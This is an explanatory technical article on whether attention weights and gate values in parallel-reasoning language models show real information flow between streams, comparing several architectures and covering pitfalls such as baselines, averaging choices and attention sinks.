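# Reading attention and gate scores as evidence of information flow between parallel reasoning streams

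## What does it mean for one reasoning stream to draw on another?

In parallel reasoning, a language model works on one question along several lines at once and then combines the results. Each line is a separate sequence of text called a stream (papers also say thread, path or worker). In the simplest systems, the streams run in isolation until the end. In others, a stream can read the internal states of its peers, the other streams it can access, while the model is still generating all of them.

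People who build such systems usually want to show that the streams cooperate, and two kinds of number inside the model are readily available as evidence. Attention weights are the proportions in which one position in the text combines information from other positions. Gates are learned numbers that scale how much a cross-stream connection adds to a layer's output. Whether a plot of either shows what one stream took from another depends on the meaning of "took", which can refer to at least four different things. Telling them apart requires some detail about how the model works.

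### Tokens, attention and the cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. It then converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. A sampler picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

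The usual architecture is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The two main parts of each layer are a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. So in an ordinary transformer, anything the model's computation carries from a peer into a stream has to come through attention.

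Attention runs in several heads side by side, eight per layer in the original model. At every position a head multiplies the current vector by learned matrices to get three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key decides how much the first takes from the second. The value is what it takes. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

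Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. In stream A, one attention head processes the newest token, whose query is (2, 2, 0, 0). The head can attend to three positions: a prompt token, a token from parallel stream B, and the newest token itself.

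| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt token | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| Token of stream B | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| Newest token of A | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (2, 2) | (0.18, 0.18) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, (0.85, 1.16). Stream B gets only about a quarter of the attention but makes the largest single contribution because its value vector is long.

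A designer can also block a link. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of forbidden positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. They used this mask to stop a position from reading later ones. If the same mask hides stream B in the example, the other two weights rise to 0.88 and 0.12 and the result becomes (1.12, 0.24). Blocking a link therefore removes the peer's contribution and also redistributes its share of attention to everything else.

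The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so inference software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. *DéjàVu* (2024), a paper on serving language models, describes how each step compares the new query with the stored keys and adds the new token's key and value to the cache. Letting stream A read stream B means letting A's queries run over B's part of the cache. *Hogwild! Inference* does this with several instances of one model on a single shared cache, and finds that modern reasoning models can work this way without further training.

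### The residual stream

The model multiplies a head's result by one more learned matrix and adds the product to the vector already at the reading position. This running vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Residual streams are different from the parallel reasoning streams, despite the similar name. Every token of every reasoning stream has its own residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as flowing vertically, up through the layers at one position, while attention carries information horizontally across positions.

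Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write an attention layer in a form that makes the separate contributions visible. Leaving out normalisation, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ becomes

$$x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}_{OV}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $j$ over all positions that $i$ can read. The number $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the vector at the source, and $W^{h}_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Each source position thus adds its own small update, and the attention weight is only one factor in it. Elhage and colleagues make a point of this: which tokens a head moves information from is completely separable from what it moves and how it writes it.

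### Isolated and communicating streams

*A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (Wang, Niu et al., 2025) divides the field by whether the streams exchange anything before the end. In non-interactive methods, the model produces several attempts independently, which are then merged, most simply by majority vote. In interactive methods, the streams exchange intermediate states during generation.

ParaThinker is a clear case of isolation with a more ambitious merger. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, trained a model to write several reasoning paths and then one answer, under a mask with two phases. While the model writes path $i$, the term that the mask adds to the score between positions $t$ and $j$ is

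$$M_{t,j}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le t \text{ and } j \text{ lies in the prompt or in path } i\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Once the paths are finished, the mask changes so that each answer token can attend to the prompt, all the paths and the earlier answer tokens. The model reuses the paths' stored keys and values, so it doesn't need to process their text again. The mask sets attention between paths to exactly zero, so only the answer can draw on other streams.

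One reason to keep streams apart is that it keeps one path's bad start out of the others. Wen and colleagues had a small model continue from the opening passages of its own failed solutions, and the longer the flawed opening, the less often the model reached the right answer. Combining streams only at the end can also improve accuracy. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller ParaThinker model scored 48.1% with eight paths of up to 16,000 tokens each. The original model scored 26.1% with a single path of that length and 41.0% with a majority vote over eight.

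The case for communication is that isolated streams duplicate work. In the scheme that Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025), in *Group Think*, propose, the next token of stream $n$ depends on the prompt $I$ and on everything that all $N$ streams have written up to step $k$:

$$x^{(n)}_{k+1}=\text{Think}^{(n)}_k\left(I, X^{(1)}_k,\ldots,X^{(N)}_k\right)$$

Independent sampling is the special case in which no stream can see the others. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for streams with different jobs, such as reading user input, thinking and replying. A token at step $t$ may attend to tokens from any stream before step $t$. Each stream therefore sees the others' tokens one step late, so tokens produced at the same step cannot inform each other. Designs link streams in different ways, but all of them let a stream use information from another stream that has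 not finished.

### Why the text does not settle the matter

When agents take turns sending each other messages, we can read what they exchanged, but streams that share a cache send no messages. Stream A's transcript contains the tokens sampled for A and doesn't show where an attention head took, for example, a third of its input from stream B.

The cache also holds more information than the transcript. Each layer's keys and values come from residual streams that the lower layers have already modified, and Elhage and colleagues believe that a token's residual stream often stores information about other tokens. The position of a full stop, for example, may carry information about the sentence before it. A reasoning stream that attends to the full stop can pick up this information, although a person reading the transcript would see only the punctuation mark.

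Comparing the two transcripts does not help much either. The streams come from the same model and the same prompt, so they will often say the same thing without any exchange. One stream can also influence another without making their texts similar. If stream A drops an approach because B is already pursuing it, A's text may not share a phrase with B's. Su and colleagues report that their model's awareness of its situation showed up in auxiliary streams when neither the visible output nor the main thinking stream mentioned it. This suggests that one stream's text is a poor guide to what the others contain, though it does not establish what passed between them.

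Attention weights are an obvious place to look for evidence that one stream draws on another, because the model already computes them for every head, layer and pair of positions. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, suggested that attention could make models more interpretable and discussed examples in an appendix.

### Four claims

"Stream A draws on stream B" can express any of the following.

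1. Availability: B's keys and values are in a cache that A's queries can reach, and no mask blocks them.
2. Attention: heads at A's positions give B's positions a noticeable share of their weight.
3. Writing: the updates that come from B's positions change A's residual stream by more than a trivial amount.
4. Dependence, or causal use: if B's content were different and all else stayed the same, A would produce something different.

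In an invented example, two streams are looking for the largest whole number that divides $n^5-n$ for every whole number $n$. Stream A has factored the expression into $(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)(n^2+1)$ and concluded that 6 always divides it, because three consecutive numbers always include a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 3. Stream B has checked the possible remainders on division by 5 and written down the lemma that $n^5-n$ is always a multiple of 5. With that lemma, A can reach the right answer, 30.

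Suppose first that the mask is open and the lemma is in the cache, but A's queries match the keys of A's own factorisation far better. All the tokens of the lemma together get a weight of 0.002, and A stays at 6. The lemma was available but barely read. Its weight is still positive because a softmax never gives an unmasked position a weight of exactly zero. If any positive weight counted as reading, the second claim would follow automatically from the first, so the second claim has to mean that the lemma's share of the attention weight is large relative to some baseline.

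One of A's heads can put half its attention weight on the full stop after the lemma and still copy almost nothing from it. This happens if the head's value and output matrices turn the vector at that full stop into one with a length close to zero. A heat map would still show a bright cell between the two streams. More generally, Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone don't account for the magnitude of the vectors they multiply.

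The third claim can also hold without the fourth in other ways. Suppose the head attends to the "5" in the lemma and adds a long vector that encodes divisibility by 5. Stream A then cites Fermat's little theorem, a standard result that implies the lemma, and answers 30. If someone swaps B's lemma for an irrelevant sentence, A may still cite the theorem, because the model learned it in training and was about to use it anyway.

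The cause can also lie deeper in the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that any component can influence any later one, because every component adds its output to the residual stream, though it may not do so in practice. Elhage and colleagues say that information persists once written unless another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do delete information. Or later components may never use it. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a significant fraction of a model's heads did little harm to its performance, so much of what heads write is dispensable, at least for the tasks tested.

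Establishing the fourth claim requires changing what B contains and checking whether A's answer changes. For example, one could replace the 5 in B's lemma with a 7 and leave everything else alone. If A now answers 42, it was using the lemma. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets the same standard for claims about circuits, the sub-networks behind a particular behaviour. Anyone making such a claim should state what happens when one removes a component, replaces its value with a baseline, or inserts the value from another run. Doing this cleanly between streams is a separate problem, because hiding B would also shift its share of attention to other positions, as in the three-token example, and later components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

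Of the four claims, dependence does not always imply the weaker ones. ParaThinker, for example, halts all its paths as soon as one of them finishes, so where a path stops depends on its peers even though the attention between them is zero. The influence runs through the scheduler, which is outside the network.

A second exception occurs inside the network, and it matters more for reading plots. Stream A may read the lemma from stream B once, at A's fiftieth token, and keep it in its own cache. When A writes "30" two hundred tokens later, its heads need to attend only to A's own fiftieth position. The weight on B can then be close to zero even though the answer still depends on B.

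## Which attention and gate scores do communicating streams produce?

The scores available to plot depend on where a model's designers put the link between streams. In some designs, the model's existing attention heads read the other streams, and the only scores are ordinary attention weights. Other designs add a separate path for reading the other streams, with its own attention weights and sometimes a gate or a router, a learned scorer that selects which positions may exchange information. Interpreting any of these scores requires knowing what it belongs to (a layer, a head, a token or a whole stream) and which other scores share a fixed total with it.

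### Shared caches

*Hogwild! Inference*, Group Think, LaneRoPE and Multi-Stream LLMs all let ordinary attention heads run over the keys and values of every stream. Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LaneRoPE*, give a formula that fits the whole family. The weight that position $i$ of stream $m$ gives to position $j$ of stream $n$ is

$$a^{(m,n)}_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q^{(m)}_i\cdot k^{(n)}_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{n'}\sum_{j'}\exp\left(q^{(m)}_i\cdot k^{(n')}_{j'}/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

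The denominator sums over every visible position in every stream, so the attention weights on a stream's own text and on its peers' text together add up to 1. The total weight on the peers' text is the cross-stream attention mass.

Each layer, head and reading position has its own set of attention weights. In a model with 28 layers of 16 heads, one new token produces 448 sets. If there are four streams of 1,000 tokens, each set has about 4,000 entries. Any heat map therefore shows a selection or an average of the weights. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention, which LaneRoPE can use, never stores the full table of weights, so researchers who want to plot them have to compute them separately.

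When peer tokens enter the softmax denominator, they reduce every other token's weight by the same factor, as happened with stream B in the three-token example of the previous section. The relative weights within the head's own stream do not change.

The shared-cache designs differ mainly in how they encode position. Many current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which treats the entries of each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. After the rotation, the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions. This works for one text, but with several streams, the twentieth tokens of streams 1 and 2 have the same position, and RoPE does not distinguish them.

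Group Think handles this by placing all streams on one virtual position axis. Cesa and colleagues describe token $i$ of stream $m$ as having position $Km+i$, where $K$ is a large gap. Suppose $K$ is 8,192, the value they use in their own training. If token 500 of stream 2 attends to token 480 of stream 1, the distance is 8,192 + 20 = 8,212. If token 500 of stream 1 attends to token 480 of stream 2, the distance is −8,192 + 20 = −8,172, so the attended token appears to lie in the future. A model trained on ordinary text has had no training on negative distances, because its mask hid all later tokens. The same content can therefore get a different attention weight depending only on which stream has the lower number, and this alone may make a plot of attention between streams look lopsided.

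*Hogwild! Inference* avoids negative distances by reordering the streams dynamically, which requires custom attention software. Each stream can then read the others' text as if it came before its own. The cache holds only one copy of each token, but a token of stream B may be at a different distance from A than from C.

LaneRoPE adds a second rotation based on the stream's number. In each pair of entries, the angle for token $i$ of stream $m$ is $i\theta_t+m\omega_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the usual frequency for pair $t$ and $\omega_t$ is a new one. The match between two tokens then depends on their distance in the text and the difference between their stream numbers. Group Think is the special case $\omega_t=K\theta_t$. Cesa and colleagues also test a version that shrinks $\omega_t$ for the slowest rotations, which they suspect suffer most from negative distances, and in some runs they train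 the frequencies.

LaneRoPE has another adjustable part that bears directly on cross-stream attention mass. It can add a bias to the score before the softmax whenever reader and source are in the same stream. If $S$ is the sum of the exponentials for a stream's own positions, $P$ the sum for its peers' and $b$ the bias, the mass on peers is

$$\frac{P}{e^{b}S+P}$$

When $S$ and $P$ are equal, a bias of 0 gives a mass of 0.5 and a bias of 2 gives 0.12, with no change in what any stream has written. Cesa and colleagues start training from a very strong bias so that the model attends to other streams only when necessary, so the mass in the trained model reflects this starting point as well as the content of the streams. *Hogwild! Inference* applies no such training, and its heads learned their attention patterns from single texts.

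Multi-Stream LLMs use the same kind of joint softmax, but the user's input is one of the streams. When the thinking stream reads the question, this counts as attention to another stream, whereas in other models it would count as attention to the prompt. A high cross-stream mass can therefore reflect nothing more than the model reading the user's input.

### Bridge: attention across streams at one step

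Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations*, keep the ordinary attention heads inside their own streams. They add a small attention block, Bridge, after every feed-forward network, and this new block is the only link between streams. At step $s$ it takes the current vector of each stream and computes

$$\text{Bridge}(X_s)=\text{softmax}\left(\text{Mask}\left(Q_sK_s^{\top}\right)\right)V_sW_O$$

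$X_s$ has one row per stream, and new learned matrices turn it into queries, keys and values. The softmax produces a square table whose rows are the reading streams and whose columns are the streams being read. Every layer computes a new table at every step. The mask removes streams that answer a different prompt or have already finished.

Each row of attention scores sums to 1 over the streams still running, including the reader, so a peer's current token competes only with the current tokens of the other running streams. The reader's own earlier text, which takes up much of the attention in a shared cache, is in a separate softmax.

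Bridge has no positional encoding, so renumbering the streams doesn't change the weights, and the asymmetry of Group Think cannot arise. It also has no cache, so a stream can read a peer's vector only at the step where the peer produces it. But that vector has already passed through ordinary attention over the peer's whole text so far, so a weight on stream B at step 300 may bring in something that B worked out at step 50. To use that information later, the reading stream has to keep it in its own residual streams and cache.

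The block is also active while the model processes the prompt, before the streams have diverged. All streams then contain the same vectors, and Dong and colleagues note that Bridge acts as a linear layer. This happens because identical queries and keys give identical scores. With eight streams, every weight is exactly 1/8, and averaging eight identical vectors gives the same vector. The cross-stream attention mass is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, even though no stream contains information that the others lack.

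The share of weight on peers also depends on how many streams are still running near the end of generation. If each stream spread its weight evenly across the running streams, including itself, this share would be 0.75 with four streams, 0.5 with two and 0 with one. A curve may fall towards the end only because some streams have finished.

Dong and colleagues initialise the new blocks to contribute nothing, which keeps the original model intact when training begins. The softmax weights still add up to 1 at that point and would produce an ordinary heat map, even though the blocks write nothing to the residual stream.

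### LACE: a gated side path

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LACE*, also leave ordinary attention within each stream and add a second path beside it. They insert this path, which they call lattice attention, in every other layer from the middle of the network to the end. Its input is the output $A_{\text{std}}$ of ordinary attention, after a learned matrix has reduced it to shorter vectors:

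$$Z=A_{\text{std}}W_{\text{down}},\qquad (Q,K,V)=\text{Proj}(Z),\qquad A_p=\text{Attention}(\tilde{Q},\tilde{K},V)$$

The tildes mark a rotary encoding that uses some entries of each query and key for the token's position and the rest for the stream's number. A gate then decides how much of the result $A_p$ to add:

$$G=\sigma\left(\text{Linear}\left([H_{\text{down}};A_p]\right)\right),\qquad O=A_{\text{std}}W_O+(G\odot A_p)\,W_{O,p}$$

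Here $H_{\text{down}}$ is a shortened copy of the layer's input, the semicolon joins the two vectors end to end, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term of $O$ is what the original model would have produced, and the second is what the side path adds.

LACE therefore has two kinds of score, attention weights inside the side path and gate values after it. It is unclear which positions share the attention weight. In the equations, a reshaping step joins the $N$ streams of $L$ tokens into one sequence of $NL$ positions, so every position can attend to all positions of all streams. But the caption of the architecture figure describes attention across streams "at aligned token positions", so token 40 of one stream would attend only to token 40 of the others, much as in Bridge.

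The rotary encoding supports the equations, because there is no point in encoding distance in the text if tokens only read others at the same position, where that distance is always zero. Most of the other evidence favours the caption. Li and colleagues describe lattice attention as running along the thread dimension, perpendicular to the token axis. They say that a longer attention context would take too many computing resources, and that they start from the outputs of ordinary attention because these already contain the context. That reasoning makes little sense if lattice attention covers the full context again. When they measure cross-thread attention, they compare the diagonal of the weight table with the rest, which suggests that the table has one row and one column per stream.

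The compute measurements in the appendix also indicate that the measured model probably used aligned positions, although the equations specify something broader. Li and colleagues ran the smaller model with contexts of 50 tokens and up to 128 streams. At 128 streams, one position would have up to 6,400 positions to read according to the equations and 128 according to the caption. The extra arithmetic rose only from 1.22% of the base model's at 4 streams to 1.29% at 128. If these totals include the attention step, a rough calculation shows that 6,400 positions would fit this small rise only if the shortened vectors had a dozen or two entries, and projections that narrow would need far too little arithmetic to account for the 1.22%. With 128 positions, vectors of a few hundred entries would fit. The paper does not reconcile the equations with the caption, and only the code could confirm which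 is right.

The gate is clearer because the formula multiplies $G$ and $A_p$ entry by entry, which gives a separate gate value for each lattice layer, stream, token and entry of the vector. Li and colleagues plot a single gate score per token, so their plots don't show any differences between entries. All the gate values can be 0.9 at once, because a rise at one token doesn't force a drop at another.

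A gate value also does not show which stream the material came from. It scales the whole of $A_p$, which is already a blend of all the streams that the side path has read, including the reader's own. Suppose lattice attention puts 0.9 of its weight on the reader's own stream and 0.1 on three peers, and the gate is 0.8. The gate passes 80% of the blend, most of which is the reader's own material. Swapping the two weights might change the gate, because the model computes it partly from $A_p$, but the new value would still not identify the source.

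### BatchParScale: a router and selected positions

In *BatchParScale* (Raaschou-jensen, Kaya and Elliott, 2026), most tokens can attend only to their own stream. Each stream has a small set of communication positions. A token at one of these positions can also attend to communication positions in other streams, provided those positions are no later than its own.

There are three ways to choose the positions. The designers can insert special tokens at regular intervals, fix a regular set of ordinary positions in advance, or let a router choose. The first two produce no score for the choice. The router computes a number $g$ from the vector $H$ at every position $t$ of stream $p$ in each layer $\ell$:

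$$g^{(\ell)}_{p,t}=u_\ell\left(H^{(\ell)}_{p,t}\right),\qquad \pi^{(\ell)}_{p,t}=\sigma\left(g^{(\ell)}_{p,t}\right)$$

The $K$ positions with the highest $g$ in each stream become its communication positions. In one model that Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues examine closely, $K$ is 12 in every layer, so the router always selects 12 positions, whether or not there is anything worth exchanging. Because selection depends on rank, a position with a $\pi$ of 0.05 can be selected if the others are lower still, and one with 0.9 can be excluded if twelve others are higher.

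The value $\pi$ also scales the output of attention at the selected positions, so that training can adjust the router. A communication position attends to its own stream and its peers in one softmax, so a low $\pi$ reduces the contribution of the stream's own text as well as that of its peers. The gate in LACE differs because ordinary attention bypasses it.

The router needs the whole sequence to choose the top 12, but during generation only the newest token is available, so a separate predictor decides from that token's vector whether it becomes a communication position. A map of selected positions shows the router's ranking if it comes from a prompt, and the predictor's decisions if it comes from generated text.

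The attention weights at a communication position have the same form as in a shared cache, but far fewer peer positions compete. A faster version of the software makes the split between own and peer text explicit. It runs attention twice, once over the stream's own text and once over the peers' communication positions, and keeps the logarithm of each denominator, $s^A$ for the stream's own text and $s^G$ for the peers'. It then merges the two outputs $y^A$ and $y^G$:

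$$y=\frac{e^{s^A}y^A+e^{s^G}y^G}{e^{s^A}+e^{s^G}}$$

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as a single softmax over both sets. The fraction $e^{s^G}/(e^{s^A}+e^{s^G})$ is the cross-stream attention mass of that head at that position, so the software already computes that mass.

We can check this with the three-token example. The scores for stream A's side were 2 and 0, so $e^{s^A}$ is $e^2+e^0$, or 8.39. Stream B's score was 1, so $e^{s^G}$ is 2.72. The mass on B is 2.72/11.11, or 0.24, as before. The output with B hidden, $y^A$, is (1.12, 0.24), and $y^G$ is B's value vector, (0, 4). Merging them in the proportions 0.76 to 0.24 gives back (0.85, 1.16).

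Tokens outside the selected set give peers a weight of exactly zero. Content from peers can still reach them, because a communication position can pick it up in one layer and later tokens can attend to that position in the next. The scores of those later tokens then show ordinary attention within one stream.

### Cache-to-Cache: one gate per layer

Cache-to-Cache connects two different models, which makes it a borderline case for parallel streams. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, call the model that provides information the Sharer and the model that uses it the Receiver. Both process the same input $X$. Before the Receiver writes its answer, a small trained network, the fuser $\mathcal{F}_n$, combines the two caches at each of the Receiver's layers $n$:

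$$C_n^{\text{fused}}(X)=C_n(X)+\mathcal{F}_n\left(C_n(X),\,C^{S}_{\mathcal{G}(n)}(X)\right)$$

$C_n$ is the Receiver's cache and $C^S$ is the Sharer's. Since the models may have different numbers of layers, $\mathcal{G}(n)$ gives the matching layer of the Sharer, counting back from the last. The transfer is one-way and covers only the input. As the Receiver generates its answer, it adds its own keys and values to the cache as usual.

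The fuser contains a component that weights the heads according to the input and a gate with one learned value per layer. During training the gate is a Gumbel-sigmoid, a sigmoid with random noise added to its input and a temperature setting. Lowering the temperature moves the output towards 0 or 1 while keeping it smooth enough for training to adjust. At inference each layer's gate is either open or closed, and it stays the same for every token and every question. The gate therefore shows at which layers the Receiver can draw on the Sharer, but not when it does so.

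Attention weights don't help here either, because after fusion the Sharer has no positions of its own in the cache. Each input token has one key and one value, and both mix material from the two models. If the Receiver gives a token a weight of 0.3, there is no way to attribute part of it to the Sharer. In Fu and colleagues' method, the two models therefore communicate through the cache, but nothing corresponds to cross-stream attention mass.

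### The scores side by side

| Design | Score | Separate value for each | Competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwild! Inference, Group Think, LaneRoPE | Attention weight | Layer, head, reading token, token read | All visible tokens of all streams |
| Multi-Stream LLMs | Attention weight | Layer, head, reading token, token read | Earlier tokens of all streams, including user input |
| Bridge | Attention weight | Layer, step, reading stream, stream read | Current tokens of the streams still running |
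| LACE | Attention weight | Lattice layer, reading token, token read | All positions of all streams (equations) or aligned positions only (caption) |
| LACE | Gate, between 0 and 1 | Lattice layer, stream, token, vector entry | Nothing |
| BatchParScale | Attention weight | Layer, head, communication position, token read | The stream's own earlier text and peers' communication positions |
| BatchParScale, with router | Router value π, between 0 and 1 | Layer, stream, token | Nothing, but selection goes by rank within the stream |
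| Cache-to-Cache | Gate, 0 or 1 at inference | Layer | Nothing |

A cross-stream attention mass of 0.5 means different things in different designs. In a shared cache with four streams of equal length, ignoring the prompt, a head that spread its attention evenly would put 0.75 on peers, so 0.5 means that it attends more to its own stream than an even spread would. In BatchParScale with four streams and 12 communication positions in each, a token at the end of a 128-token sequence can attend to 128 positions in its own stream and at most 36 in peers. An even spread would put 0.22 on peers, less than half of 0.5. In Bridge, 0.5 is below an even spread if four streams are running and equal to it if two are.

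A LACE gate has a value of 0.5 when its linear layer outputs zero, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the value isn't a share of anything. A single Cache-to-Cache gate cannot be 0.5 at inference, but an average over layers can, and it would mean that half of the gates are open.

Equal scores from different designs also multiply different things. A weight in a shared cache multiplies the value vector of a single token, and a designer can trace it back to a word in a peer's text. In Bridge and LACE, the vector already includes context from the peer's earlier tokens, so the word at that position may have little to do with what the receiving stream gets. The router value in BatchParScale scales a stream's own material together with that of its peers.

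The two designs also differ in when a stream can read a peer's lemma. With a shared cache, the stream can go back to the lemma at any later step, so a low weight on it at step 500 at least shows that the stream isn't reading it directly then. A stream in Bridge can't go back to the lemma's own tokens. At step 500 it can get the lemma from the peer's current vector, if that vector still carries it, or from whatever it kept from earlier steps. A low weight on the peer is evidence against only the first route, and a high weight doesn't show that the stream is reading the lemma.

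## How are attention weights added up into a measure of exchange between streams?

To say how much stream A reads from stream B, a researcher has to reduce thousands of attention weights per head to one number. The first step is simple addition. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and reading position $i$, the mass on stream $n$ is the sum of the weights on all positions $j$ that belong to it:

$$m^{\ell,h}_i(n)=\sum_{j\in n}a^{\ell,h}_{ij}$$

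In this notation, the cross-stream attention mass is the sum of $m_i(n)$ over all peers. *PackCache* (2026), a paper on video generation, also adds up attention by region. It divides the cache into the text prompt, a starting image, each earlier frame and the current frame, and compares how much attention each region receives.

Averaging $m$ over A's positions, heads and layers gives one row of shares, with an entry for the prompt and one for each stream. The rows for all streams form a stream-by-stream matrix, in which the row is the reader and the column is the stream it reads. Bridge computes such a matrix directly at every step, so the researcher only has to average. In a shared cache, the researcher has to build the matrix, and several choices in building it affect the result.

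### Choices that change the result

Suppose one of 16 heads puts 0.96 of its weight on peers and the other 15 each put 0.02 there. The mean over heads is about 0.08, the same as if every head had put 0.08 on peers. The maximum, 0.96, reveals the specialised head, but it can't be read as a share of total attention. If another head puts 0.98 on A's own text, the two maxima add up to 1.94. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of heads, because there are more chances for an extreme value.

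In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) used both the mean and the maximum over heads to test whether translation models drop words such as "not" because those words receive too little attention. Both measures led to the same conclusion, but a single specialised head could make them disagree in other models.

Attention also varies by layer and generation step. In *PackCache*'s video model, early steps attend more to past frames, while later steps attend mostly within the current frame, especially in a deep layer. Averaging over all layers and steps would hide both differences.

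The choice of reading tokens matters just as much. If a stream puts 0.9 of its attention on peers at ten decisive tokens and 0.1 at the other 290, its mean is 0.13. That average is accurate, but finding when the exchange happened requires the weights at those ten tokens.

The measure also depends on whether it counts a stream's attention to its own positions. Suppose stream A puts 0.20 of its attention weight on stream B, 0.06 on C and 0.04 on D. If only peers count, their shares are 67%, 20% and 13%. The shares would be the same if all three weights were a hundred times smaller and A hardly attended to its peers. Shares can show which peer A attends to most, but they have to be reported with the total weight on peers, here 0.30, to show how much A attends to them overall.

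Averaging over readers causes a less obvious problem. In the following invented matrix, which leaves out the prompt, each stream attends much more to itself than to any one peer, and equally to its three peers.

| Reader | On A | On B | On C | On D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
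| Mean of all four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A and B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Averaging over all four readers makes attention look perfectly even. Averaging over only A and B makes these two streams appear to favor each other, although A gives B no more attention than it gives C. The attention masses that Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues report for BatchParScale are also pooled over readers, so they cannot separate a stream's preference for itself from a preference for a peer with the same text. Reporting the diagonal of the matrix separately solves this problem.

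### The uniform baseline

A mass can only be interpreted relative to the number of tokens that share it. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, each of four streams has 300, and the newest token of stream A places a mass of 0.30 on its peers. The peers hold 900 of the 1,300 positions, so a head that spread its attention evenly would place 900/1300, or about 0.69, on them. The mass of 0.30 is less than half of that even share.

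The baseline changes during generation. When every stream has written $s$ tokens, it is

$$u(s)=\frac{3s}{100+4s}$$

which is 0.21 after 10 tokens, 0.60 after 100 and 0.69 after 300. A curve of peer mass can therefore climb steeply at the start even if the heads have no preference at all. If the 0.30 is an average over all 300 of A's tokens, the right comparison is the average of $u(s)$, about 0.59, and not its final value.

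An even spread of attention is a reference point, and a trained head should not be expected to follow it. Many heads put more weight on recent text, which is usually the stream's own. Attention mass on peer streams that falls below the baseline may reflect this preference for recent text more than a lack of response to the peers' content. The baseline also treats all positions alike, but in most language models one position differs greatly from the rest.

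### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is useful to it. Many heads then put most of their weight on a position with little content, often the first token, called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a position that gets a great deal of attention but contributes little meaning. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

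The first token suits this role because the mask lets every later position attend to it but lets it attend only to itself, so attention never changes it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that training therefore encourages the model to send surplus attention there.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) defines sink mass as the share of attention on the first position. This share can be very large. In a text of 160 tokens, a sink mass near 0.5 is about eighty times what the first position would get if attention were spread evenly.

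Suppose the same thing happens in the four-stream example, and half of A's attention falls on the first token of the prompt. The peers then have 0.30 of the remaining 0.50, or 60%. With the sink excluded, an even spread would give them 900/1299, which is still 0.69. Excluding the sink therefore raises the peers' share from 43% to 87% of the even share. A still attends to its peers slightly less than evenly, but the sink accounted for most of the apparent shortfall.

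If the remaining 0.20 consists of 0.15 on A's own stream and 0.05 on the rest of the prompt, an average token of A's own text gets 1.5 times as much weight as an average peer token. A's attention to recent text could easily explain this mild preference.

Sinks can also form outside the prompt, on full stops and line breaks, and every peer writes plenty of these. If 0.20 of the 0.30 falls on line breaks in B, C and D, the cross-stream mass is mostly sink weight, and the correction has to go in the opposite direction. In a translation model, the words of the output attend to the source sentence, and all of this attention counts as "cross". *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) gives a typical distribution in which the mark at the end of the source sentence takes about 83% of this attention and the content words about 12%. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion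 Language Models* (2025) finds sinks that move from one generation step to the next, so excluding a fixed position would miss them.

Correcting for sinks requires finding them first. One method, described in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, adds up the attention each token receives from all readers and flags tokens far above the average, with a threshold that can be as high as 1,000 times the mean. A threshold that high does not work for short texts. In a sequence of 1,300 positions, the average token receives a total of 1, so a token that receives half of every reader's attention has a total of 650 and would not be flagged.

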